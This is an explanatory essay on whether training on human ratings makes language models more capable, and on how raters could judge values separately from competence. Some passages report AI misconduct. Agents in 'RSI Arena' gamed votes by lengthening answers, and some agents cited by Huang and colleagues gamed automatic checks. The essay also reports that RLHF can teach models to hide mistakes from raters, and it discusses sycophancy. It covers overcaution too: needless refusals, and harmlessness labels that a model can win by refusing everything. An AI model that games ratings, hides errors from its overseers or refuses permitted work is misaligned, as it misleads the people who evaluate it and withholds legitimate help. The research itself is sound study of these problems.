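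Training on answers from one pair of search models, two sizes of ZeroSearch, seems to have harmed Qwen3-8B, which then scored 1.3 points lower on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. The two sizes had learned to search in simulated environments, and Sun and colleagues suspect that these environments differed in difficulty, so the models differed in more than skill. Pairs from another family, SSRL, failed in a similar way. The ZeroSearch drop may also be chance, because MuSiQue scores for other models in the study varied by about three points between random seeds.

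Sun and colleagues checked their labels against the known answers. Only about a fifth of the pairs contained exactly one correct answer. In those pairs, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of search pairs, but in only about 66% of maths pairs. Of every 100 DeepSeek pairs, about 16 had the right answer labelled as better, 8 had the wrong answer labelled as better, and 76 did not differ in correctness. Training on these pairs still produced the largest gain from any single pair of models in the study.

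The researchers add that in most of the remaining pairs both answers were wrong. This is hard to believe for the DeepSeek pairs, because those two models score 83.6 and 70.2 on GSM8K. The check required an exact match and may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. The 66% figure is therefore uncertain, but a model can clearly learn from labels that are often wrong.

### From size labels to human raters

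The labels in these experiments came from GPT-4 or from the sizes of the models, not from people. The results show that training on comparisons can make a model more capable, but human ratings would do the same only if they tended to favor similar answers.

In one respect, human labels look similar to size labels. In blind comparisons, raters tended to prefer the larger of two otherwise similar models, at least up to a point. Their choices would be noisier than size labels, but random noise mostly means that training needs more pairs. Suppose human labels match the size labels 64% of the time and the mismatches are random. Of every 100 pairs, 64 push the model one way and 36 push it the other, leaving a net push of 28. A developer would need about $1/0.28^2$, or 13, times as many pairs to get as clear a signal as perfectly consistent labels would give. At 90% agreement, the developer would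 need 1.6 times as many.

The choice of labeller made little difference in one experiment. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best set of Qwen pairs, and its labels matched the size labels on 80.5% of them. The Tülu model averaged 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 when trained on the size labels. GPT-4o's labels did make answers about 200 characters longer on one test. Human labels would probably have a similar effect.

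Biases that raters share are a greater worry, because more comparisons strengthen them. In the Qwen data, the chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so a preference for longer answers cannot have produced the gains. Human raters with that preference might have reversed some of those labels.

A size label can also reflect differences that no rater would notice. If the smaller model's program contains a hidden bug, the size label counts against that program even if nobody has found it. A human rater who misses the bug will judge the two programs by something else. Over many pairs, a model can learn from size labels to avoid such bugs. It can learn this from human labels only if raters detect the bugs or prefer some visible feature that goes with correct code. The capability a model can gain from human ratings therefore depends more on what raters can check than the capability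 it can gain from size labels.

The content of the pairs matters too. If both answers are right, or both make the same mistake, even a perfect rater's choice can't teach the model to be more correct. If the chosen answers are far worse than the model's own, the gain may be small, as it was with the pairs from the two smallest Qwen models.

A direct test would have people label the same Qwen pairs and train the same Tülu model on their choices. If its GSM8K and MMLU scores rose about as much as with size labels, the raters' choices would carry information about capability. If only its AlpacaEval 2 score and answer length rose, the raters would mostly have been rewarding style. Another run with random labels would show how much of either change came from the training procedure.

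## Does training on human ratings raise general capability, and is that an objection?

Training on human ratings has usually changed general benchmark scores much less than it has changed the ratings. Several developers have measured both, but few varied only the ratings.

### Scores before and after

Most developers finetune a model on human-written answers before RLHF, so a later gain in capability could come from those answers rather than from the ratings. Bai and colleagues skipped that stage. They trained a language model to behave as if their assistant prompt were always in front of it, then used RLHF on crowdworkers' choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. When the models answered questions without solved examples, RLHF lowered the average score of the smaller models and raised that of the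 two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models didn't improve.

When the researchers put several solved examples before each question, the gain disappeared, and the large models scored about the same with RLHF as without it.

Bai and colleagues call the losses an alignment tax and the gains an alignment bonus. They welcomed the bonus because it meant that a developer could align a large model without making it worse at other things. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count the same gains as a capabilities externality. The small models may have done worse because they were learning from text unlike their own, since most of the answers that the crowdworkers compared came from 52-billion-parameter models.

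Large models can still lose some skills during RLHF. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage, and labellers liked the answers just as much. This suggests that RLHF had weakened existing skills without teaching the model anything incompatible with them.

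OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares scores before and after RLHF for a stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. An average can hide gains in one subject and losses in another, but such a small change makes it unlikely that RLHF made GPT-4 much more knowledgeable.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on many public sets of comparisons, some labelled by people and some by language models, and measured skills separately. Good data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while factual knowledge hardly changed. Synthetic data gave the best results, so human choices weren't the most effective labels even for the skills that improved.

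### When agents trained on votes

The second stage of *RSI Arena* is a more recent test, in which the agents had three more days and the votes on their assistants. Huang and colleagues gave each agent between 213 and 276 comparisons to use as it liked. Each comparison included the questions, both models' answers and the verdict. GPT-6 Astra finetuned its assistant on this feedback and older training data. Nine of the ten agents ran DPO or a similar method, though not necessarily on the votes alone.

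Most of the assistants gained in human ratings. Their median progress on the benchmarks rose by only 2 points, where 100 points is the distance from the base model to NVIDIA's own assistant. The direction of the change depended on the type of test:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge | conversations over several turns | +6 |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | +5 |
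| Arena-Hard | chat answers, with a language model as judge | +4 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | −2 |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level knowledge | −3 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | −4 |

These changes are small, and each agent ran only once. Still, if the votes had made the assistants more capable in general, knowledge and programming should have improved along with conversation. A few hundred comparisons may be too few for that, since Bai and colleagues had well over a hundred thousand. Also, no agents got the extra three days without the votes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of more training.

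Some agents concluded from the votes that they should change how their answers looked. One decided that length was "the only lever" and rewrote its system prompt and training answers to produce longer replies. Another used a preference model to choose between versions of its assistant. By the agent's own measurement, that model predicted the votes about as well as answer length did. Others found real faults, such as incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals. Fixing a needless refusal makes an assistant more useful without teaching it anything new.

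The first stage allows a rougher comparison, with more training data. Six agents finished with preference training and four used only supervised finetuning. The preference-trained assistants had an average style-controlled rating of 1,024, compared with 940 for the other four. Their average benchmark progress was also higher, at 49% compared with 44%, but only because of Astra's assistant. Without it, the preference-trained group's average falls to 43%, while its lead in the ratings is still 70 points. The agents chose their own methods, so the better agents may have been more likely to choose preference training. They also used public data such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. Even so, the pattern is the same as in the second stage, with a clear difference in what people preferred and hardly any in benchmark scores.

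### Adding a skill and eliciting one

A model's score can rise because training gave it a new skill, or because training got it to use a skill it already had. Researchers call the second *eliciting* a capability. The difference is easiest to see when the model can try more than once.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 2% of its attempts, so it scores 2% on a benchmark that allows one attempt. With 100 independent attempts, it solves such a problem at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Now suppose training raises the single-attempt rate to 50%. The benchmark score is 25 times as high, but the chance of success within 100 attempts has only risen from 87% to nearly 100%. The training has mostly made an existing skill more reliable. If the model had never solved such a problem before training, with any prompt and any number of attempts, a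 50% rate would mean it had learned something new. Most real cases lie between these two.

The best evidence comes from an experiment on code by Bai and colleagues. They gave the usual RLHF to models already finetuned on Python. Hardly any of the crowdworkers' conversations involved programming, and most of the workers probably couldn't program. Automated tests then checked whether the models could complete working functions from short descriptions. RLHF made the smaller models worse and the larger ones better. The 52-billion-parameter model improved whether it had one attempt or 100, even after the researchers tuned the sampling settings separately for each version.

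The skill behind the improvement at 100 attempts must have been there before the model was trained on ratings. When the researchers put a couple of code examples in front of each problem, the code model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF model. They suggest that RLHF helped by improving the model's general ability to follow instructions. In another test, they put buggy code into the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code, and RLHF gave no advantage.

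The benchmark results fit this explanation. A model can infer from a few solved examples what kind of answer a test requires. If RLHF helps only when those examples are missing, it probably provides much the same information. The preferences of OpenAI's labellers partly fit the explanation, since a good prompt recovered about half of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3.

Ratings may still add skills that these benchmarks don't measure. Exams and short coding tasks don't test whether a model can keep track of a long conversation or notice that a request lacks a necessary detail. Raters do see these things, and the gain on MultiChallenge is weak evidence that training can improve them. It is weak because the model had already read millions of conversations, so it may already have had these skills and needed only a little training to use them.

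Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by a benchmark score alone, and the score can also change for reasons unrelated to skill. In *RSI Arena*, the assistant that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained lost 18 points of benchmark progress in the second stage, much of it because of answer format. On GPQA, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line, compared with 80 before. A model that learns to write that line will score higher even if it has learned no science. To claim that ratings had added a skill, a researcher would need to give the old model the best available prompt and several attempts, judge the answers by their content, and train a control model on the same texts with shuffled labels.

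How much the distinction matters for safety depends on who is using the model. An expert who wants help with an attack could already use an elicited skill by writing a careful prompt, while someone who types a plain request could not. Eliciting skills therefore improves what a model does for ordinary users, and increases what a company can earn from it, more than it improves what the model can do at its best.

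### The case against preference training as safety work

Hendrycks and his co-authors want safety researchers to avoid work that raises general capability as a side effect. Companies already fund the development of more capable models because they can sell them, while few people work on safety. If those few work on making models more useful, they do work that others would have done and leave less time to solve safety problems.

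Ren and colleagues listed the usual arguments for and against alignment research and called both lists dubious. The first argument in favour is that a system might do what people asked instead of what they wanted, like the genie in the lamp. The second is that a system's skills might carry over to new situations while its goals do not. The third is that capability differs from "aimability", meaning how readily people can direct a system towards a chosen goal.

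One argument against, made in 2022, is that people prefer smarter models. Another is that training on task preferences is only "business alignment". If alignment means satisfying people's preferences in general, it also requires building an artificial general intelligence. Many preferences don't deserve to be satisfied. People scroll through feeds and later regret it, and some want to hurt others. The preferences people would have if fully informed are more attractive, but nobody can compute them.

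These lists contradict each other less than they seem to. Aimability may be real and matter a great deal, and a table of choices between summaries may still measure it poorly. Ren and colleagues use the lists to argue that researchers need to measure whether a research area is distinct from capabilities, because verbal reasoning can't settle it.

One of the paper's results strongly supports its conclusion that preference alignment behaves like another capability benchmark. On MT-Bench, some of the best base models, with no chat training, scored higher than many chat models. A developer can therefore spend more on pretraining, climb a ranking meant to measure alignment, and advertise the result as progress on safety.

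But the correlation is across models, while the objection to RLHF is about the effect of training one model. Taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. Similarly, more capable models may get better ratings even if training on ratings adds little capability. In *RSI Arena*, benchmark scores and ratings rose and fell together across the first assistants but changed almost independently in the second stage. The measurements give good support to Ren and colleagues on the misuse of alignment scores, but much weaker support to the claim that collecting ratings makes models more intelligent.

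The same experiment shows that ratings can be a badly misleading measure of safety. MiniMax's assistant gained 68 points in the ratings relative to NVIDIA's over three days, while its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, worsened from 2.6 to 24.5. DeepSeek's assistant gained 172 points, and its StrongREJECT score improved from 12.2 to 1.2. Judged by the votes alone, both assistants had improved. The agents' instructions never mentioned safety, so neither result is typical of alignment work.

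Hendrycks could reply that a single round of training understates the effect. Better models write better answers, people compare those answers, and the next model learns from the comparisons. Bai and colleagues tested this loop by training two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set contained only answers from early models, while two thirds of the other came from models that earlier feedback had improved. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the second set, so the loop works, at least by the raters' standards. It also became harder to continue, because the preference model predicted 74% of choices between early answers but only 67% of choices between the latest ones. No one ran general benchmarks on the two models to see whether capability had also grown.

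### The case that the acceleration was small

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that the work had been worth doing and had sped up AI only slightly. He wrote that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their products, and that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that safety researchers can't contribute much to total progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to.

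Christiano argued for RLHF because researchers need simple solutions before they can work on harder ones. People can predict how human oversight will fail, but they learn more by building it and watching. More ambitious proposals, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, need the same parts. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate answers. Both train a system on the judgement of an expensive overseer, as RLHF does. Christiano added that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have come later but more abruptly.

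The obvious counterexample was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. One commenter argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3, and that its success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and that its underlying model was considerably stronger than the original GPT-3. He believed supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

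The two sides tried to settle this with a pair of OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second had gone through RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which it was modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the pretraining data or other methods between the two.

A more important problem with the comparison is that human ratings apparently shaped both models. According to a commenter who cited OpenAI's own index of models, text-davinci-002 had learned to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. A small gap between the models suggests that the choice of training algorithm made little difference, but it can't show that the ratings were unimportant.

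Christiano and his critic eventually accepted an estimate of $200 billion to $500 billion for total investment in AI that year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because investment prompted by a chatbot goes more directly into general AI than most investment does. Both figures cover the effect of the whole release, at least half of which the critic credited to RLHF. They are informed guesses, and nobody has a way to check them.

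The benchmark evidence mostly supports Christiano's side of the argument. A gain of 0.3 points for GPT-4 is not much of an acceleration, and the gains in code that Bai and colleagues found were no larger than those from a short prompt. The evidence on usefulness favours his critic. Labellers preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, and a company can sell what people prefer. If RLHF did hasten more powerful AI, it probably did so mostly by making existing models into products that attracted users and money. The worry that preference training makes models more profitable is therefore better supported than the claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors that it makes them more generally intelligent.

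Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by raising capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters by making something happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit before calling the total negative. He is right, but the timing matters for the harm as well as the benefit. If safety researchers gained from having RLHF a year or two early, companies also had it early.

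Some of the benefit that Christiano expected did arrive. Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF and found that it can teach a model to hide its mistakes from raters. One would want to discover that kind of failure in a question-answering model rather than in something more powerful.

### Gains on tasks that are hard to measure

Another defence is to accept that RLHF raises capability and ask which capabilities it raises. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied how a system can learn from teachers who know different things. In their experiments, a program learned to control a simulated walking figure from the choices of four simulated teachers, each reliable in only one area. The program earned an average reward of 259 when it picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always picked the best-qualified one.

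Daniels-Koch and Freedman also answered a questionnaire about the effect of their work on safety and on capabilities. They conceded that learning from feedback had already brought large capability gains in language models and might bring dangerous AI sooner. But they argued that developers need human judgement for goals that are hard to specify, such as AI alignment research, and can optimise profits or clicks without it because these are easy to count. Better feedback should therefore help progress on safety-relevant tasks keep up with progress on other tasks. They expected the net effect to be good but said they were uncertain, and cited Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposite view.

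*RSI Arena* supports the first part of this argument, since training after the votes improved conversation slightly but did not improve programming. The second part is more doubtful. Human feedback helps with a task that is hard to measure only if the raters can recognise good work, and on difficult questions they often can't. Alignment research is a particularly hard case, because experts disagree about what good work looks like. The walking experiment has the same limit. Its program could use the identity of the most reliable simulated teacher, which a developer with real raters has to find out.

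### Rewards that a program can check

When Hendrycks and Christiano wrote, the reward for training a chat model usually came from a preference model. Developers now also train on problems whose answers a program can check, as Lambert's 2025 textbook describes. The program can run code or compare a number with the known solution. This costs less than using a rater, and headings in the answer don't affect the result.

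Huang and colleagues let the agents in *RSI Arena* choose their own methods. The agents did similar things, although they mostly used such checks to select training data. Four of the ten generated data with models and verified it automatically. GLM-5.3 sampled answers to 14,949 mathematics problems and kept the correct ones, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro wrote 5,553 instruction-following examples and tested each with code.

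For mathematics and programming, this considerably weakens the objection to human ratings. A company that wants a better programming model no longer depends on people choosing between two answers, so an alignment team that collects such choices probably adds little to what the company would achieve anyway. The same change also weakens the case for RLHF as safety work, because a better preference model has less control over a model's behaviour if other rewards produce more of it.

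Human ratings still matter where no program can check the answer, as with advice, explanations and long reports. Capability and alignment are also hardest to separate on these tasks. A system that gives more accurate answers to questions its overseers can't judge has become more useful, and may also have become more honest about what it knows. Christiano lists such questions among the problems he most wants researchers to work on. Huang and colleagues cite several studies in which AI agents gamed or overfitted automatic checks, so developers will probably keep asking people to judge the results too.

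Some people in the debate suggested that safety researchers leave ordinary RLHF to the companies that need it for their products, and work on the failures it won't fix. Christiano's position is closer to this than his defence of past RLHF work might suggest. He doesn't automatically count progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and he thinks researchers have to show which failure each project addresses. By that standard, a method that helps raters find hidden errors would count as progress on alignment even if it also made the model better at programming. A higher win rate wouldn't be enough on its own, and Hendrycks would presumably agree with him about that.

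## Asking raters about values instead of usefulness

The simplest way to follow Hendrycks's advice is to ask raters which answer is less harmful or more honest, instead of which is more useful. This works only if raters can judge harm or honesty without relying on how competent an answer looks.

### Separate tasks for help and harm

Alongside their helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues ran another in which crowdworkers tried to make a model misbehave, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery. At each turn the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. The task produced about 44,000 comparisons, well under half as many as the helpfulness task.

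The two questions measured different things. Preference models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, because the two can conflict. If someone asks for help with a robbery, a better plan is more helpful but also more harmful. Preference models trained on both sets of comparisons could judge both qualities, and larger models did so more reliably.

Judging harm also seems to involve less capability. Bai and colleagues note that a model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that" to every harmful request. It only has to recognise such requests, which takes much less skill than answering ordinary ones well. Hendrycks would presumably welcome this, since training on harmlessness labels should do little to make a model smarter.

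But a label that rewards refusal carries little information about values. At one stage, many of the trained models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model more like a hostage negotiator, which would explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it. The models couldn't learn this from the data, because workers always continued from the more harmful answer, so later turns contained no examples of a good response to a harmful request. Early on, some workers had been asked to pick the least harmful answer while also trying to provoke harm, and they occasionally got confused and chose the wrong one. Negotiation also takes skill, so raters who rewarded it would again be rewarding capability. A more detailed question about harm may therefore separate values from capability less well than a crude one.

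Bai and colleagues asked their two questions about different conversations, but Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, asked both about the same pairs of answers. With help from AI, 28 full-time annotators judged which answer was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They also chose the better answer overall, weighing help against harm.

Ji and colleagues then trained three small Llama-based models on each kind of label and compared every trained model with its starting version. With the single overall label, the trained models won 81% to 84% of comparisons on helpfulness and 86% to 89% on harmlessness. With separate labels, they won 87% to 88% on helpfulness and 87% to 94% on harmlessness. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the training method also changed. The runs with the single label used ordinary RLHF, while the runs with separate labels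 used Safe RLHF, which raises helpfulness while trying to keep predicted harm below a limit.

Researchers still train on both datasets. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses them to train models for several goals at once, so how these workers understood "harmful" still affects new experiments.

### Several scores for one answer

Raters can also score several qualities of each answer. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated this at the chip company NVIDIA with stronger models and about 1,000 annotators. They scored each quality from 0 to 4, with at least three people scoring each answer, compared with one in *HelpSteer*.

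The table shows how closely each quality correlates with helpfulness in the two datasets, and how well raters agreed in the newer one. The agreement measure, weighted kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 | Agreement between raters, 2024 |
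|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness scores account for about 89% of the variance in helpfulness scores. If correctness is a sign of capability, these raters' helpfulness scores largely reflected capability. This is some of the strongest support so far for the view that people prefer smarter models when they judge usefulness, but it concerns correctness as the raters saw it. They were not coding experts, for example, so the researchers removed most programming prompts.

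Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher in the newer dataset because nearly all its answers were coherent, so their helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. Better measurement could also have raised the correlation. Combining several people's scores removes some of the random error that weakens it, and the newer helpfulness scores are more spread out, which can strengthen it.

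The instructions to raters also explain part of the overlap. They define correctness to include completeness, and helpfulness as how well the answer fits what the user wanted. An answer that omits half the request therefore loses points on both, even if everything in it is true. One worked example does distinguish the two qualities. The prompt asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The reply "No" gets 4 for both qualities, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness.

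Verbosity hardly correlated with helpfulness (0.06), whereas visitors to *RSI Arena* usually chose the longer answer. Asking about verbosity separately may have made the annotators less likely to reward it. But the correlation covers answers to thousands of different prompts, some of which call for one word, so the annotators could still have preferred the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

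### The halo effect

In the halo effect, a good impression of one quality raises the scores people give for other qualities. For example, a rater might give a polite, well-organised answer about tax 4 for helpfulness, then 4 for honesty without checking whether the model invented a figure. If this happens often, a question about honesty will partly measure competence or polish, however carefully the team words it.

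A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose honesty and usefulness are unrelated, and each score is the sum of the true quality and the rater's overall impression, which have equal variance. When one person gives both scores, the same impression enters both, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5. When different people give them, only the part of the impression that raters share enters both. If that part makes up half the variance in impressions, the correlation falls to 0.25. Hiring more raters won't bring it to zero, because almost everyone shares some impressions, such as a liking for tidy prose.

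Having one person rate the answers in two separate passes is cheaper than using separate raters. The rater scores all the answers for honesty, then scores them for usefulness on another day. By then the rater will have forgotten most of the first scores, but will still have the same tastes and gaps in knowledge.

The *HelpSteer2* annotators gave all their scores for an answer together, and the agreement figures suggest that a halo was at work. Treat the 0.79 agreement on helpfulness as the correlation between two people's scores. The averages of two separate groups of three raters should then correlate at

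$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} = 0.92.$$

Agreement on correctness was also 0.79. If one group scored helpfulness and another scored correctness, we would expect a correlation of at most about 0.92, even if the two were the same quality. The published figure of 0.943 is higher, which suggests that some of the raters' errors affected both scores. If that figure comes from individual scores rather than averages, the limit is 0.79 and the excess is much larger. This calculation is rough, since kappa is not quite a correlation, and it doesn't show how closely the two scores would correlate without the halo effect. Measuring that would require different raters to score helpfulness and correctness on the same answers.

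### Knowing what is right and doing it

Even ratings free of the halo effect would be of little use here if more capable models did better on values anyway. Ren and colleagues tested this on benchmarks of values, using the same capability score and rank correlation that gave 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. They scored each benchmark so that higher means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to behave worse.

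| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | not guessing from stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3% |
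| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

ETHICS scores are a problem for the 2022 advice from Hendrycks and his co-authors to model human values. Hendrycks helped create ETHICS to test those values, but its scores correlate more strongly with capability than the Arena ratings they criticise do. The 95% interval for the ETHICS correlation, based on 26 models, is about 0.64 to 0.92, so the correlation is high even at the lower end.

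The advice still partly holds, because it was about training. A correlation across models shows that smarter models know more about ethics, not that teaching a model about promises and duties makes it better at programming. But the result does rule out using moral knowledge as a measure of values that is independent of capability.

Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing moral knowledge from propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. ETHICS tests moral knowledge by describing a situation and asking for a judgement, so a model that reads carefully and has learned more about human norms will get more questions right. The sycophancy test instead gives the model a reason to answer wrongly, by telling it which answer the user would like. A model can know the right answer and still give the other one, just as a con artist may understand exactly what his victim feels and exploit it.

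Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring, and BBQ shows why. When its questions lack the facts needed for an answer, the correlation between scores and capability is −37.3%. When an added sentence or two supplies those facts, the correlation is 76.8%, because the test then measures reading comprehension. Some developers have nevertheless reported scores on the version with the facts as a safety result.

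The sycophancy score correlates negatively with capability, and slightly more strongly than the Arena ratings correlate positively, so it isn't independent of capability either. If a team asked raters which of two models flatters less, the weaker model would often win, and a preference model trained on those choices could learn to favour other traits of weak models. The bias tests' correlations with capability are closest to zero, although none is measured precisely with so few models.

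Programs, not human raters, scored these tests, so the results show only how values and capability are correlated in the models. Human raters would add their own errors, including the halo effect.

### What an overall preference leaves out

Asking about values separately would be unnecessary if people already considered safety when they chose the better answer. Doctors judging medical advice should be especially likely to do this. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries who had used MOOVE, a platform for evaluating medical AI. A clinician saw two answers to a clinical question, without knowing which models had written them, and chose the better one. The clinician also scored each answer on several criteria from −2 to +2, where a negative score means the content could mislead or endanger a patient.

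The full dataset has 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models. For 5,168 of them, Elhassan and colleagues had all the scores and features needed for a detailed comparison. They report how often the chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one on a criterion, and how often it scored no higher. Subtracting one figure from the other gives the ties:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
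|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

Depending on the criterion, 39% to 46% of the votes therefore showed no safety advantage, and 19.8% showed none on any criterion. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

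That seems too strong for single votes, because nearly all the missing signal comes from ties. When clinicians did see a difference in harmlessness, they preferred the answer they rated as safer 93% of the time. The halo effect may inflate this figure, since someone who has just chosen an answer may be reluctant to score it as more dangerous.

The conclusion holds up better for what a vote can't express, such as whether the answers are safe. Two answers with the same score may both be safe or both be dangerous, and the vote is the same either way. In questions about electrocardiograms (ECGs), which required a model to read a heart trace, 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A clinician who compares two wrong readings still picks a winner, and that win raises a model's rating as much as any other. A model can therefore lead a ranking and often be unsafe. The most preferred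 model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place. These percentages aren't a fair comparison because the models didn't all answer the same cases, but neither failure rate could have been inferred from the ranking.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested what predicts the votes, using pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of how well a model fits choices, where 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness together gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, which they describe as surface features slightly outweighing safety. All the features together gave 0.731, less than the sum of the two, so the two groups must largely predict the same votes. Completeness also isn't obviously a surface feature, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

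Two of the four criteria in the table, accuracy and clinical reasoning, are about competence. The chosen answer scored higher more often on these two than on the others. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that an overall preference carries more information about competence than about caution.

### Which questions to ask, and what they cost

Asking raters about correctness, completeness or overall quality won't separate a model's values from its competence. Asking which answer shows better moral judgement probably won't either, because that question measures the kind of knowledge that the ETHICS benchmark tests. Asking which answer is less harmful works better, but a model can win by refusing to answer.

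The most promising questions are about a specific act in a situation that tempts the model to do the wrong thing. For example, a user asks the model to confirm a false belief, shows it a weak poem in the hope of praise, or asks something that nobody knows. The rater then judges only whether the model accepted the false belief, overpraised the poem, or claimed to know the answer. Weak and strong models can both pass. The team should tell raters the relevant facts, because otherwise a rater who shares the user's false belief will mark flattery as honesty. This recommendation is inferred from the benchmarks and from how raters behave on other questions, and it still needs to be tested with people. The choice of answers to compare also matters, because the weaker of two models may flatter less for reasons unrelated to its honesty training.

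Raters don't always agree on narrow questions. In *HelpSteer2*, they agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness, probably in part because almost every answer was coherent, which left few real differences to agree on. The same will happen with honesty if nearly every answer in the sample is honest. On MOOVE, experts agreed more on fairness and expressed confidence than on accuracy, with harmlessness in between, so factual questions aren't necessarily the easiest to agree on.

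Low agreement raises costs because a team needs more raters to get a reliable average. If we again treat kappa as a correlation, an average with a reliability of 0.9 takes two or three raters for helpfulness (kappa of 0.79) and about 12 for coherence (0.43).

Wang and colleagues raised agreement between raters on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71 by clarifying the instructions, bringing in extra raters when the first three disagreed, keeping the three ratings that agreed most, and having people review every annotation. Removing the answers that still divided raters raised it to 0.79. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations. If three remained for each answer, they had collected about six per answer, or 12 per pair of answers, whereas Bai and colleagues collected one choice per pair.

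The extra care in rating may have produced better training data. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model as a preference model on about 10,000 of their own pairs, and it got 88.8% of a standard set of comparisons right. The same model trained on more than 160,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues got 73.9% right. The newer data also had better answers and numerical scores, so careful rating explains only some of the gap.

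Using a separate rater for each question to avoid the halo effect costs more, mainly because every rater has to read the answers. Suppose reading a pair of answers takes two minutes and each question takes another 15 seconds. One person can answer five questions in 3.25 minutes, while five people answering one question each need 11.25 minutes in total. At $8.50 an hour, roughly what Ji and colleagues paid in Beijing, each pair costs 46 cents with one rater and $1.59 with five. American or expert raters would cost far more.

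A team could keep most of the savings from using one rater per pair by assigning separate raters to only a few hundred randomly chosen pairs. If scores for honesty and correctness correlate much more strongly when one person gives both than when different people give them, the team needs to correct for a halo effect. If the correlations are about the same, one person can answer all the questions and the team can spend the money on more pairs.

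## Choosing the pairs and adjusting the analysis

A team can make the ratings depend less on capability while still asking raters which answer is more useful. It can change which answers it pairs, or correct for capability when it analyses the votes.

### Where the quality gap comes from

An answer's quality depends partly on the model that wrote it and partly on chance, because a model that samples its words at random does better on some attempts than on others. If $m$ is a model's average quality on a prompt and $e$ is the luck of one attempt, the quality gap between two answers is

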